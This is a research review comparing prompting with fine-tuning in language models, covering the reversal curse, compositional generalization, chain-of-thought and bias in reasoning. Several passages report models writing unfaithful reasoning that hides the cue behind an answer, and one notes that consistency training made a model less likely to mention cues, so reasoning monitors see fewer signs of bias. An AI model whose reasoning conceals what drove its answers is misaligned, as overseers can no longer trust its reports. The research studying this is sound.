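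It is also harder to be sure that a current model has not been fine-tuned on the relevant data before it is prompted, because developers train these models on many tasks after pretraining, and those tasks may include old public datasets. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that Qwen-2.5-7B had already been trained on MNLI, because it did much better on MNLI than the other models, whether prompted or fine-tuned. If so, comparing its prompted and fine-tuned versions would compare two models that had both adapted to MNLI.

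## New combinations of known facts and rules

SCAN illustrates the other kind of rare combination, in which a model must combine parts it has only seen separately. Prompting has shown a clearer advantage on some tests of this kind than on HANS. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same invented facts either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then tested it on statements that followed from the facts but did not appear among them. Prompting usually did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on an expanded version of the same data often did better than prompting.

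### The reversal curse

The simplest of these tests reverses the order of a known fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Some facts had the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others had the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. Given a description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and 0% if the name had. In the second case, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

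Larger models, a dataset of 40,000 documents and extra facts in both orders did not help. Prompt tuning did not help either, although Berglund and colleagues tried it on only one fact. Prompt tuning leaves the model's own weights fixed, so keeping the weights fixed does not seem to be enough to avoid the problem.

When the prompt included the fact itself, all four sizes of GPT-3 reversed it at least 96% of the time. This was an easier test, however, because the prompt contained only that fact and three worked examples, so the model did not have to find the fact among many others.

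Models seem to have the same weakness with facts learned in pretraining. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the parent's name seldom comes first in the pretraining data.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by putting the whole training set in the prompt, or a random eighth of it for the largest sets. The table gives an example from each of their main tests.

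| Test | A fact in the data | What the model has to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversals | "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." | The name, given the description | Prompting nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| Nonsense reversals | "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Glon are less dangerous than femp | Prompting better, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | All troff are yomp | Fine-tuning above chance, prompting much better |
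| Reversals within a web of facts | "gruds are a type of abmes" | Abmes include gruds | Fine-tuning above chance, prompting better |
| Held-out categories | Only the category's parent | Everything that follows from the parent | Hard for both, prompting barely better |

They scored the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, without listing those answers in the prompt. Each celebrity question had four possible names, so the fine-tuned model's near-zero score is worse than guessing. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored about as well as guessing. Some celebrities' names had appeared at both the beginning and the end of training sentences, while the correct names in the test had appeared only at the beginning. Because of this dataset bias, the fine-tuned model always preferred a name it had seen at the end, whatever the description said.

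The fine-tuned models may have got some syllogisms right by association. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", a model may give "All X include Z" a high probability only because it links X with Y and Y with Z. The same association would lead to a wrong conclusion if the statements began with "some".

The last two tests use an invented world of 110 categories. It has the structure of real animals and objects, but nonsense words replace the nouns, adjectives and verbs. "Gruds" are dogs, "abmes" are mammals and "rony" means warm-blooded. About 2,200 short articles describe this world. If gruds were a held-out category, the articles would say only that gruds are abmes, and the model would have to infer that gruds are rony.

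Nonsense words prevent the model from using facts it learned in pretraining, but they may also make prompting look worse than it is. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, prompting became much less accurate.

Prompting's advantage also depends on the model. All the main results come from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The smaller Flash-8B did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

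These tests of factual knowledge were not few-shot, either. The prompt had to supply the facts as well as show the model which task to do, and a random sample of 16 sentences would usually have left out the one a question required. The results are therefore evidence that models use information more flexibly when it is in the prompt, but not that a few examples protect them from dataset bias.

The gap extends beyond Gemini and nonsense words. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) invented 75 news items and wrote 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters did well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on it. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters had difficulty even when the news was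 in the prompt.

### Why fine-tuning fails on reversals

Models like GPT-3 learn to predict each word from the words before it. For a sentence in which A comes before B, training therefore raises

log p(A) + log p(B | A)

The reversed question asks for p(A | B). By Bayes' rule,

p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / p(B)

so the training sentence does contain information about the answer. But nothing in training requires the model to do this calculation. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on the sentence changes how the model represents A, so that it contains information about B, without making the matching change to B. When the fact is in the prompt, the model can use both parts of the sentence as it answers, so their order matters much less.

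Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which part of training enables a model to reverse facts. Ordinary fine-tuning of Google's Gemma 3 4B again led to reversal scores near zero. They then put a copy of each fact, with some words hidden, before the full version, so that the model sometimes had to predict A after seeing B. Accuracy rose to 45.0% on the celebrity facts and 16.7% on nonsense comparisons. BERT-large, which they trained to fill in hidden words, scored 86.4% and 60.2%. When they never hid A, all four scores fell to 0%.

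Even the successful models did not seem to store a single fact that works in both directions. A fact and its reverse had very different activations, as if the model had stored two separate facts. (Coda-Forno and colleagues looked only for simple linear relationships between the two, so they could have missed a more complicated connection.)

Other changes to training also help. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which is pretrained partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' performance on reversals.

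Fine-tuned models may also have learned more than the reversal test shows. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned chat models on the celebrity facts and asked them for names with and without four options to choose from. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The open-question score measures how many of the reference answer's words the model produced.

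| Order in training | Open question | Four options in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | 86.1 | 31.4 |

When the training text put the name before the description, the model could not produce the name but could usually recognize it in a list of options. When the description came first, the model could produce the name but did little better than guessing when choosing from a list. Lin and colleagues think models recall facts about people by starting from the names in a question. This would not help in the second case, because a model trained with the description first cannot recall the description from the name.

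### When related facts help

Fine-tuned models did better than chance at reversals on the web of facts, probably because other facts supported the same answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may not learn that eagles are a type of bird. But if the training data also includes the fact that eagles have wings, the model can use that fact to associate eagles with birds.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested how much these associations help by training transformers from scratch on a larger version of the invented world. The models did fairly well on reversals when the data contained strong associations. Accuracy fell when the researchers weakened the associations by taking the right and wrong answers from the same branch of the hierarchy, so that the answers had similar properties. Some of the success on reversals therefore came from a kind of shortcut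 that works when similar things have similar properties but would fail on an exception, such as a bird that cannot fly.

Another of their tests shows more directly that a model can learn two things and fail to combine them. They gave it codebooks that each translate 40 symbols into other symbols. Some entries appeared in a codebook's definition but never in an example of an encoded message. After training, the model could recite the definition. It could also encode messages with these entries when the definition was in the prompt, but it almost always failed without it.

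Putting a relevant training document back in the prompt solved most of the problem for both codebooks and simple reversals. But this worked only if some training documents had given the model practice at using information from earlier in the text. Without such documents, accuracy on the hardest tests was only about 6% for codebooks and 12% for reversals. The flexibility of in-context learning thus seems to depend on earlier training. *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports that training a transformer from scratch to learn from examples in its input made it better at handling new combinations.

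### Adding the model's inferences to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues addressed this problem in Gemini by prompting a language model to draw the missing inferences and then fine-tuning on them. They asked the model to rephrase each sentence and state what followed from it, and included worked examples in the prompt, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips".

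Next, they put the whole training set in the prompt, picked out one document, and asked the model for all the consequences it could find by combining that document with the others. They added these inferences to the original data, split the documents into sentences, and fine-tuned Gemini on the result. The test prompts no longer included the facts.

With the expanded data, fine-tuning came close to prompting on the celebrity reversals and often beat it on the other tests. The expanded data even improved answers to rephrased questions about facts already in the training data.

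Splitting the documents probably helps because, when one document states a fact and then rephrases it, the model can predict the second sentence from the first, so the loss is low and the weights barely change. Park and colleagues found a strong version of this effect. They had Qwen models write questions about each news item and answer them with the item in the prompt. Fine-tuning on the questions and answers alone nearly closed the gap with prompting in mathematics and coding for the larger models. When the news item preceded each question during fine-tuning, the models learned almost nothing.

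The claim that fine-tuning cannot generalize to new combinations is therefore too strong. A model can store a reversed fact in its weights and produce it later without help. Fine-tuning on the original sentences fails because it never trains the model to make the prediction that the test requires. However, the expanded data often explicitly includes the tested inference, which means that much of the generalizing happens in the prompt and fine-tuning mainly stores the result.

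The remedy also requires some idea of which inferences will matter. Lampinen and colleagues' prompt already contained examples of reversals, one of the inferences they tested. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues argue that retrieving documents when a question comes up is more flexible, because nobody has to predict the question during training. However, their system does not show how to find the right documents, since the researchers made sure the prompt always included a relevant one.

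Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model worse at using those facts when they are in the prompt. This happened at some point in most of Park and colleagues' training runs, even as the models got better at answering without the facts in the prompt. Longer training often reversed the decline.

### Held-out combinations of rules

The original Gemini study also included a test closer to SCAN, in which the model had to learn a procedure instead of facts. Lampinen and colleagues invented "derivatoids", which transform mathematical expressions a little as derivatives do, but with different rules. Three of the rules are:

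- b^x becomes x^b
- sin(x) becomes meep(x)
- u × v becomes v × u + du × dv, where du and dv are the derivatoids of u and v

For example, 35^x × sin(x) becomes sin(x) × 35^x + x^35 × meep(x). The training examples might multiply exponentials by polynomials and logarithms by trigonometric functions, while the test multiplies exponentials by logarithms, so the model has seen each type of function but not that pair.

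With only a few examples, prompting generally did better than fine-tuning. As the number of examples grew, fine-tuning's scores rose while prompting's stayed about the same. Both methods did about as well on new pairs as on familiar ones, so fine-tuning's disadvantage came from learning the procedure with so few examples, not from combining the rules.

The result is harder to interpret because the score measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. When the problem is a product, the first half of the correct answer is the same product with its factors swapped, so a model could get partial credit without knowing the rules for exponentials or logarithms. Lampinen and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary.

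### Patterns hidden in the examples

Yin, He and colleagues (2024) compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, using problems with a hidden pattern that makes them easier. In 3×(1+2)−(2−2)×(4+1), for instance, the second term is zero, so the model can ignore it. They tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, either fine-tuned on 1,600 examples or prompted with up to 32 demonstrations. The table shows the models' average accuracy in percent.

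| Task | Hidden pattern | Before | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Some terms are always multiplied by zero | 27.3 | 74.7 | 59.3 |
| Predicting a program's output | Some functions have no effect on it | 37.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |
| Relations between entities | The questions concern the same few entities | 36.3 | 48.5 | 66.3 |
| True-or-false logic | One part of the expression decides the answer | 58.5 | 56.5 | 68.4 |

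Prompting did better than fine-tuning for every model on the last three tasks. On arithmetic, fine-tuning did better for four of the seven models, by 21 to 40 points. Yin and colleagues made only one pass through the training data, so Ghosh and colleagues' objection to short fine-tuning also applies here.

Finding hidden patterns is useful in these tasks, but it could be harmful if a pattern came from dataset bias. Yin and colleagues therefore also gave the models examples with the pattern and tested them on problems without it. They report that the prompted models used the patterns better without losing as much general reasoning ability.

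They also tested Qwen1.5-1.8B on problems from outside the range of its examples. On arithmetic, fine-tuning's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 32.1% and prompting's from 63.4% to 34.5%, so fine-tuning lost its lead. On true-or-false logic, fine-tuning fell to 0.1% and prompting to 24.7%. Guessing would get about half right, so many of the answers were probably in the wrong form.

### Translating sentences into queries

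Earlier researchers tested new combinations with semantic parsing, which translates a sentence into a formal query or command. For example, a model might see "Book a meeting with Jake" and "Who is Jake's supervisor?" in training and then have to translate "Book a meeting with Jake's supervisor".

In these tests, prompting often did much worse than fine-tuning. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning Google's PaLM on whole training sets and prompting it with examples from the same sets that resembled the new sentence. The prompts averaged about 12 to 60 examples, depending on the dataset. The table shows accuracy in percent.

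| Test | PaLM 62B, fine-tuned | PaLM 62B, prompted | PaLM 540B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS: new sentence structures | 93.6 | 44.8 | 58.8 |
| CFQ: new combinations in questions about films and people | 53.4 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| GeoQuery: new types of geography query | 85.1 | 64.1 | 76.6 |
| GeoQuery: longer queries | 44.2 | 40.6 | 57.9 |
| SMCalFlow-CS: calendar requests that combine two skills | 51.1 | 6.4 | 11.7 |

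Even the 540-billion-parameter model beat the smaller fine-tuned model only on longer queries. One likely reason is that models rarely see these query languages in pretraining, so they have to learn the language as well as the new combination from the prompt.

A fine-tuned T5 model with 11 billion parameters tended to make errors that matched common combinations in its training data. For the question "what river flows through m0", where m0 stands for a place name, it wrote a query for a river located in m0. The code for a river located somewhere occurred 51 times in the training data, and the code for a river running through somewhere only 4 times. In 72% of the model's errors on the test containing this question, the wrong sequence was more common in training than the right one. The two senses of "rare combination" overlap here, because the model failed to combine parts it knew and produced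 a more frequent combination instead.

Qiu and colleagues also compared prompt tuning with fine-tuning on T5. On one set of GeoQuery tests, whose combinations were designed to be as different as possible from those in training, T5 averaged 81.2% with prompt tuning and 67.6% with fine-tuning. On the calendar requests, it scored 23.6% with prompt tuning and 59.2% with fine-tuning. Keeping the model's weights fixed, as prompt tuning does, can therefore greatly improve or greatly reduce accuracy on new combinations, depending on the task.

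Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, tested four families of prompted models on CFQ, SCAN and GeoQuery. Larger models generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy on new combinations, but only OpenAI's Codex models scored above 1% on CFQ or SCAN. The larger Codex model got about 16% of SCAN's new combinations right. The models had to answer directly, whereas least-to-most prompting has the model solve simpler subproblems first.

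The choice of demonstrations can matter as much as the choice between prompting and fine-tuning. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022) tested several ways of picking 24 demonstrations from the training set to prompt code-davinci-002, and compared the results with those of a much smaller fine-tuned T5 model. The table shows accuracy in percent.

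| Test | T5, fine-tuned | Random demonstrations | Most similar to the input | Chosen to cover the input's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, ordinary test | 90.3 | 53.7 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| GeoQuery, new types of query | 85.9 | 49.7 | 78.0 | 82.1 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 36.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 | 73.7 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, two skills combined | 50.0 | 2.0 | 50.3 | 69.7 |

Choosing the demonstrations most similar to the request can fill the prompt with near-copies of one another. For the request about Jake's supervisor, the prompt could contain many examples of booking meetings and none of looking up a supervisor. Choosing demonstrations that together cover all the words of the request makes it more likely that the prompt contains examples of both, so that the model only has to combine them.

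## What chain-of-thought adds and where it fails

Even when the demonstrations cover every word of a request, the model must still combine the parts in one step. Chain-of-thought lets it combine them in stages and write down each intermediate result before using it.

### Why written steps can help

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) give the example question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopedia articles about countries name the capital but usually don't describe its climate, while articles about cities do. A model trained on them has seldom seen France mentioned together with the climate of Paris. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it only has to make kinds of predictions it made often in training.

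For a known fact A, an unknown C and an intermediate fact B, the calculation is

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A)

This holds if A adds no information about C once we know B. The model can learn both probabilities on the right from data in which A and C never appear together.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that reasoning steps help in a simple case, a chain of variables in which each training example shows only two neighbors. Under their assumptions, a model that answers directly about two distant variables can only guess. If it works through the variables between them, its answer is a weighted average of the true probability, with weight λ, and a guess, with weight 1 − λ. The squared bias is then (1 − λ)² times that of the direct answer, or 4% of it if λ is 0.8.

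They also trained small transformers on samples from artificial networks of 100 linked variables, and never showed certain strongly related pairs together. Writing intermediate variables first made the predictions for these pairs more accurate, even when the model chose the intermediates itself. But this worked only when the variables in each sample were close together in the network. When the variables that appeared together had little influence on each other, the model had no reliable intermediate steps, and its predictions stayed close to each value's overall frequency.

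This explains how written steps could help with SCAN, where every rule is familiar and only the combination is new. There is less reason to expect them to help with HANS, because a model that associates word overlap with entailment can write that association as one of its steps.

### Solving SCAN in parts

*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with the SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The command splits into four smaller ones:

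| Part | Actions |
|---|---|
| look right | turn right, look |
| look around right | the previous line, 4 times |
| look around right thrice | the previous line, 3 times |
| walk twice | walk, walk |

Joining the last two lines gives the full answer of 26 actions. No single step is difficult, although the whole command may be new to the model.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned this into a two-stage prompting method. The model first splits the command into parts, following 8 demonstrations, then translates the parts one at a time, following 14 others. Each answer goes into the prompt for the next part, so the model already has the actions for "look right" when it reaches "look around right".

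They tested the method on SCAN's length split, in which the test commands require longer action sequences than the training commands. The table shows accuracy in percent for three OpenAI models. (The text-davinci-002 results come from only 100 commands.)

| Method | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Plain chain-of-thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
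| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

Plain chain-of-thought did no better than answering directly, although its prompt contained the same 14 worked translations. The improvement came from splitting the command first and building each answer on the previous ones, not from writing steps alone.

Ordinary sequence models trained on SCAN do poorly on the length split. Researchers have built specialized models that combine neural networks with symbolic rules, but these train on the whole training set of over 15,000 examples, while least-to-most prompting used 22 demonstrations and no training.

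However, the people who wrote those 22 demonstrations knew how SCAN works. Zhou and colleagues intended the 14 translations to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, so the model did not have to discover any rule from the data. SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, which is why 8 demonstrations are enough to show how to split any command. The model also wrote its answers in a shorthand such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script then expanded, so it never had to write out the long sequences. (The other two methods used the same shorthand, so it does not explain the difference between them.)

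The result is strong evidence that a prompted model can apply known rules in new combinations, but much weaker evidence that it could find the rules itself, as a network trained on SCAN has to. The method is harder to use on ordinary language, which has no 20-rule grammar to copy into a prompt.

Even with the rules supplied, the model failed on 13 commands in the length split, either by misapplying "twice" or "thrice" after "around" or by treating "after" as "and". In one case it correctly worked out that "run around right" repeats an action pair 4 times, but then repeated the pair 9 times for "thrice" instead of 12.

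Small errors matter more in longer chains. Zhou and colleagues also asked code-davinci-002 to join the last letters of a list of words, after demonstrations with two and three words. As the lists grew from 4 words to 12, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 74.0% with least-to-most prompting and from 84.2% to 31.8% with plain chain-of-thought. If the errors are independent, the model added each new letter correctly about 97% to 98% of the time with least-to-most prompting.

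### Reasoning that follows a pattern in the prompt

Least-to-most prompting works because the demonstrations are a good guide to the task. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of a misleading pattern by reordering the answer options in the demonstrations so that the correct one was always (A). According to Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, models then wrote reasoning to justify (A) on a new question without mentioning the pattern.

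Chua and colleagues tested nine such influences on OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one test, they put a black square next to the correct answer in every demonstration and next to a wrong answer in the final question. In this and most of the other tests, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it than when it did not. The square raised that rate by 52 percentage points, even though the model reasoned step by step before answering.

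The two-rule formulas suggest why chain-of-thought can fail to correct the bias. Every demonstration fits both "choose the correct answer" and "choose the marked answer", so the prompt contains no evidence against the second rule. Chain-of-thought adds no such evidence because the model generates it from the same prompt.

A model's reasoning often does not reveal what biased its answer. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 biased answers from the original and fine-tuned models by hand. When a user had suggested an answer or the prompt contained an argument for one, GPT-3.5 mentioned that influence in 4% of cases. The models never mentioned most of the other influences.

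The reasoning can also be logically consistent. One economics question was about what would produce stronger growth, and the prompt pointed to "a falling stock of capital goods". The model's explanation was that a falling stock could mean businesses were investing in more efficient technology. On MMLU, 27.2% of all GPT-3.5's responses in the test were biased but coherent in this way. A reader who didn't know the answer could easily find them convincing.

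Step-by-step prompting can also strengthen biases already in the model. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used three sets of questions about stereotypes in which "unknown" was always an option and always the right answer. Compared with asking for a direct answer, adding "Let's think step by step" lowered the share of "unknown" answers by an average of 8.8 percentage points across three OpenAI models.

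In one example, the model had to choose the more accurate of two sentences about a wounded American soldier. The sentences were identical except for the soldier's name, Mike in one and Chen Lang in the other. The model chose "not known" when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it wrote that Mike was an American soldier but that it could find no information about Chen Lang's nationality, and it chose Mike.

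Shaikh and colleagues say the exact mechanism is hard to identify. A stereotype may be an easy step for the model to write because the association appeared often in its training data.

Step-by-step prompting lowered the share of unbiased answers by about 18 points for text-davinci-002 but raised it by about 2 points for text-davinci-003. The models differ only in that text-davinci-003 had improved reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make its highly rated answers more likely. Telling the models to treat people equally and choose "unknown" when information was missing also helped. With that instruction, step-by-step prompting lowered the share by nearly 12 points for text-davinci-002 and about 1 point for text-davinci-003.

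### When the answer does not depend on the steps

A model can also write correct steps and not use them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how this develops by training small transformers from scratch on arithmetic problems with one written step:

a × b − c → d − c → o

Here d is the product of a and b, and o is the final answer. The numbers wrap around after 96, so one training example is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. A trained model can get the final answer from the written step or directly from the original problem. To find out which it used, Wang and colleagues replaced d with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

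When the training data had no errors, the models used the written step, probably because it contains one operation and is easier to learn from than the original problem, which contains two. In another experiment, the researchers corrupted the written step in 10% of the training examples and the original problem in 1%. The model first learned to use the step, which gave it about 90% accuracy. With more training, it learned to ignore the step and reached about 99%. It still wrote the step because the training text contained one.

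As with dataset bias, the cause is the average loss, which does not require the answer to depend on the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues introduced a shortcut using problems of the form (a ± b) × c → d × c → o, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 37. When c is 0, 2 or 19, the answer is often 0, so they treated these values as shortcuts. Changing the intermediate result d affected the model's answer less in these problems than in the full set. They concluded that shortcuts lead models to skip steps.

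This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that always used the written step would show a similar difference. Since d is multiplied by c, changing d cannot change the answer when c is 0. When c is 19, the answer depends only on whether d is odd or even. If the three values of c are equally common, a perfect step-by-step model would give the same answer after about 52% of random changes to d, compared with about 8% on the full set. The other measures have the same problem, since a wrong d can still lead to the right answer. The experiment with corrupted steps is more convincing. But all the models were tiny, and none had the reinforcement learning that developers use for current reasoning models.

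### Training that reduces biased reasoning

Chua and colleagues fine-tune the model to correct biased reasoning. In their method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a question step by step without a misleading cue. They then add a cue that points to a random answer and train the model to give its original reasoning anyway. This training doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

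They trained GPT-3.5 on only one kind of cue, a user suggesting an answer, and tested it on new questions with all nine kinds. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the rate of biased answers. For the order of the options, it shows how often the model changed its choice when the order changed. The control model had the same amount of extra training on its own answers, but without cues.

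| Influence | Before | Control | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| A square marks the answer | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| A demonstration has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt argues for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight influences not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The training cut the effect of a user's suggestion by 86% and the average effect of the other influences by 37%. Although it trained the model on users' suggestions, it also made the model less likely to follow the misleading square pattern in its demonstrations, which is particularly relevant to dataset bias. In this case, fine-tuning reduced a bias that appeared under few-shot prompting.

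BCT requires a version of the prompt without the bias, which doesn't always exist. For example, multiple-choice options have to come in some order, and BCT barely reduced the effect of that order.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found further limits in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, which tested BCT on GPT OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. BCT reduced the bias used in training, a misleading argument in the prompt, but not the average of five other biases. It also made the model less likely to mention a cue that had changed its answer. This is to be expected, since the model learns to copy reasoning from a prompt without a cue. Someone monitoring the reasoning for bias would therefore see fewer signs of it, even in answers that are still biased.

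Their alternative, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning and leaves the model free to write any reasoning. It samples many responses to a question with and without the cue, and gives each response to the cued version a reward of

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

T is 1 if the response chooses the suggested answer and 0 if it does not, p is the share of responses that choose it with the cue, and p_ref is the share without the cue. If p is 40% and p_ref is 5%, a response that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.21 and one that does not gets +0.14. When p equals p_ref, every reward is zero.

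Rate matching reduced the average effect of the five other biases on GPT OSS 20B without making the model less likely to mention them. However, the model became less likely to mention the misleading argument it had trained on, so the method only partly avoided the problem.

It is also unclear whether consistency training teaches a model to judge a cue or only to ignore it. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions of the training, including BCT and rate matching, on two small models that answered without chain-of-thought. Cues that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as cues that named a wrong one. In most cases, the training worked much less well when the cue came after the answer options instead of before them. When the cue came at the very end of the prompt, two of the four versions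 removed less than a tenth of its effect.

These models seem to have learned to give less weight to a particular kind of text in a particular place. Like balancing a dataset, this helps most when the developer already knows the misleading pattern.

### Reasoning models on shortcuts and unusual combinations

Reasoning models are language models trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before answering. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested several of them on sentences that put familiar words in unusual combinations. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" describes ordinary events, so a model can guess who did what without working out the grammar. "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" has the same structure, but the usual associations give the wrong answer.

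The researchers made the sentences harder by nesting up to six clauses inside one another. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the longest sentences, without and then with extended thinking.

| Questions | Usual combinations | Unusual combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: who did what | 80.9 → 94.6 | 43.0 → 91.9 |
| Medium: counting the participants, following the grammar | 55.7 → 84.1 | 57.4 → 71.0 |
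| Hard: causes and consequences | 18.0 → 58.8 | 15.6 → 60.8 |

On the easy questions, reasoning reduced the gap between usual and unusual sentences from about 38 points to 3. This is the clearest sign that reasoning can replace reliance on familiar associations. But on the medium questions, it widened the gap from almost zero to 13 points. DeepSeek's and Google's models also improved a lot with reasoning, but they gained more on usual sentences than on unusual ones.

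The written reasoning contains some direct signs of the shortcut. When a sentence said that a bicycle "orbited", Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "cycled around" instead because that made sense for a bicycle. Longer reasoning also led to mistakes on simple questions. Asked to count the participants in a sentence, Claude and DeepSeek's model first found the right number and then switched to a wrong one. On sentences with only one nested clause, thinking lowered Claude's accuracy on medium questions about unusual combinations from 95.0% to 82.5%.

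Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes models worse. In one task, models predicted students' grades from details such as hours of study and sleep. Study time was the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the real grades. With no demonstrations, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress as its reasoning got longer. Sleep and stress sound plausible but predict grades less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini also got worse, while the open model Qwen3-32B got better.

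Demonstrations largely solved the problem. When the prompt included the records and grades of 16 real students, Claude Opus 4's predictions stayed closely tied to study time however long it reasoned. These demonstrations were random examples from the same data, so they showed which facts mattered, whereas in the tests with squares and reordered answers, the researchers chose demonstrations that pointed to the wrong rule. Few-shot prompting can correct a model's reliance on a shortcut or create it, depending on what the examples have in common.

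Some models also used the wording of famous puzzles as a shortcut. Gema and colleagues wrote questions that resembled the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. The answer is one. The models often tried to apply the paradox's well-known solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant sentences, probably because the extra text made the puzzle harder to recognize. However, the researchers designed these tasks to find failures, and the models remained highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer.

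A reasoning model can give a correct answer without valid reasoning. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) measures how often models choose the right label on questions about time without giving a valid argument for it. The average was about 8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For two smaller models trained to imitate R1, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it was 28% and 26%. The paper attributes these cases to statistical shortcuts, but a model could also have found the answer correctly and explained it badly.

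### How much comes from prompting and how much from training

On SCAN, most of the improvement came from the prompt. Switching code-davinci-002 from plain chain-of-thought to least-to-most prompting raised its accuracy by 83.5 points. Training also mattered, since the older code-davinci-001 scored 39 points lower with the same prompt. For stereotypes, the prompt was the same, and whether step-by-step reasoning hurt or slightly helped depended on the model's training.

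It is harder to tell how much of a reasoning model's gain comes from its training and how much from the reasoning it writes before answering. Turning on Claude's extended thinking raised its accuracy by up to 49 points on the longest sentences. But Anthropic had already trained the model to reason this way, so the comparison doesn't show how much a model without that training would gain from being asked to think step by step. Madhusudan and colleagues also compared DeepSeek V3 with R1, its reasoning counterpart, but those models differ in both their training and how much they write before answering. A cleaner test would ask one model to reason step by step about the same unusual combinations before and after reasoning training.

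## Bias introduced by the examples in the prompt

A model can pick up a misleading pattern from its prompt even when its weights are fixed. Turpin and colleagues deliberately misled models by reordering answers, and Chua and colleagues did so with black squares. Ordinary demonstrations with correct answers can also mislead models.

### Hindsight Neglect

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One of the 11 winning tasks, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether somebody was right to take a bet. The prompt starts with ten solved examples. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. He plays and loses $900, and the answer is that he made the wrong decision. In another, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance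 of earning $250. He earns the $250, and the answer is that he made the right decision.

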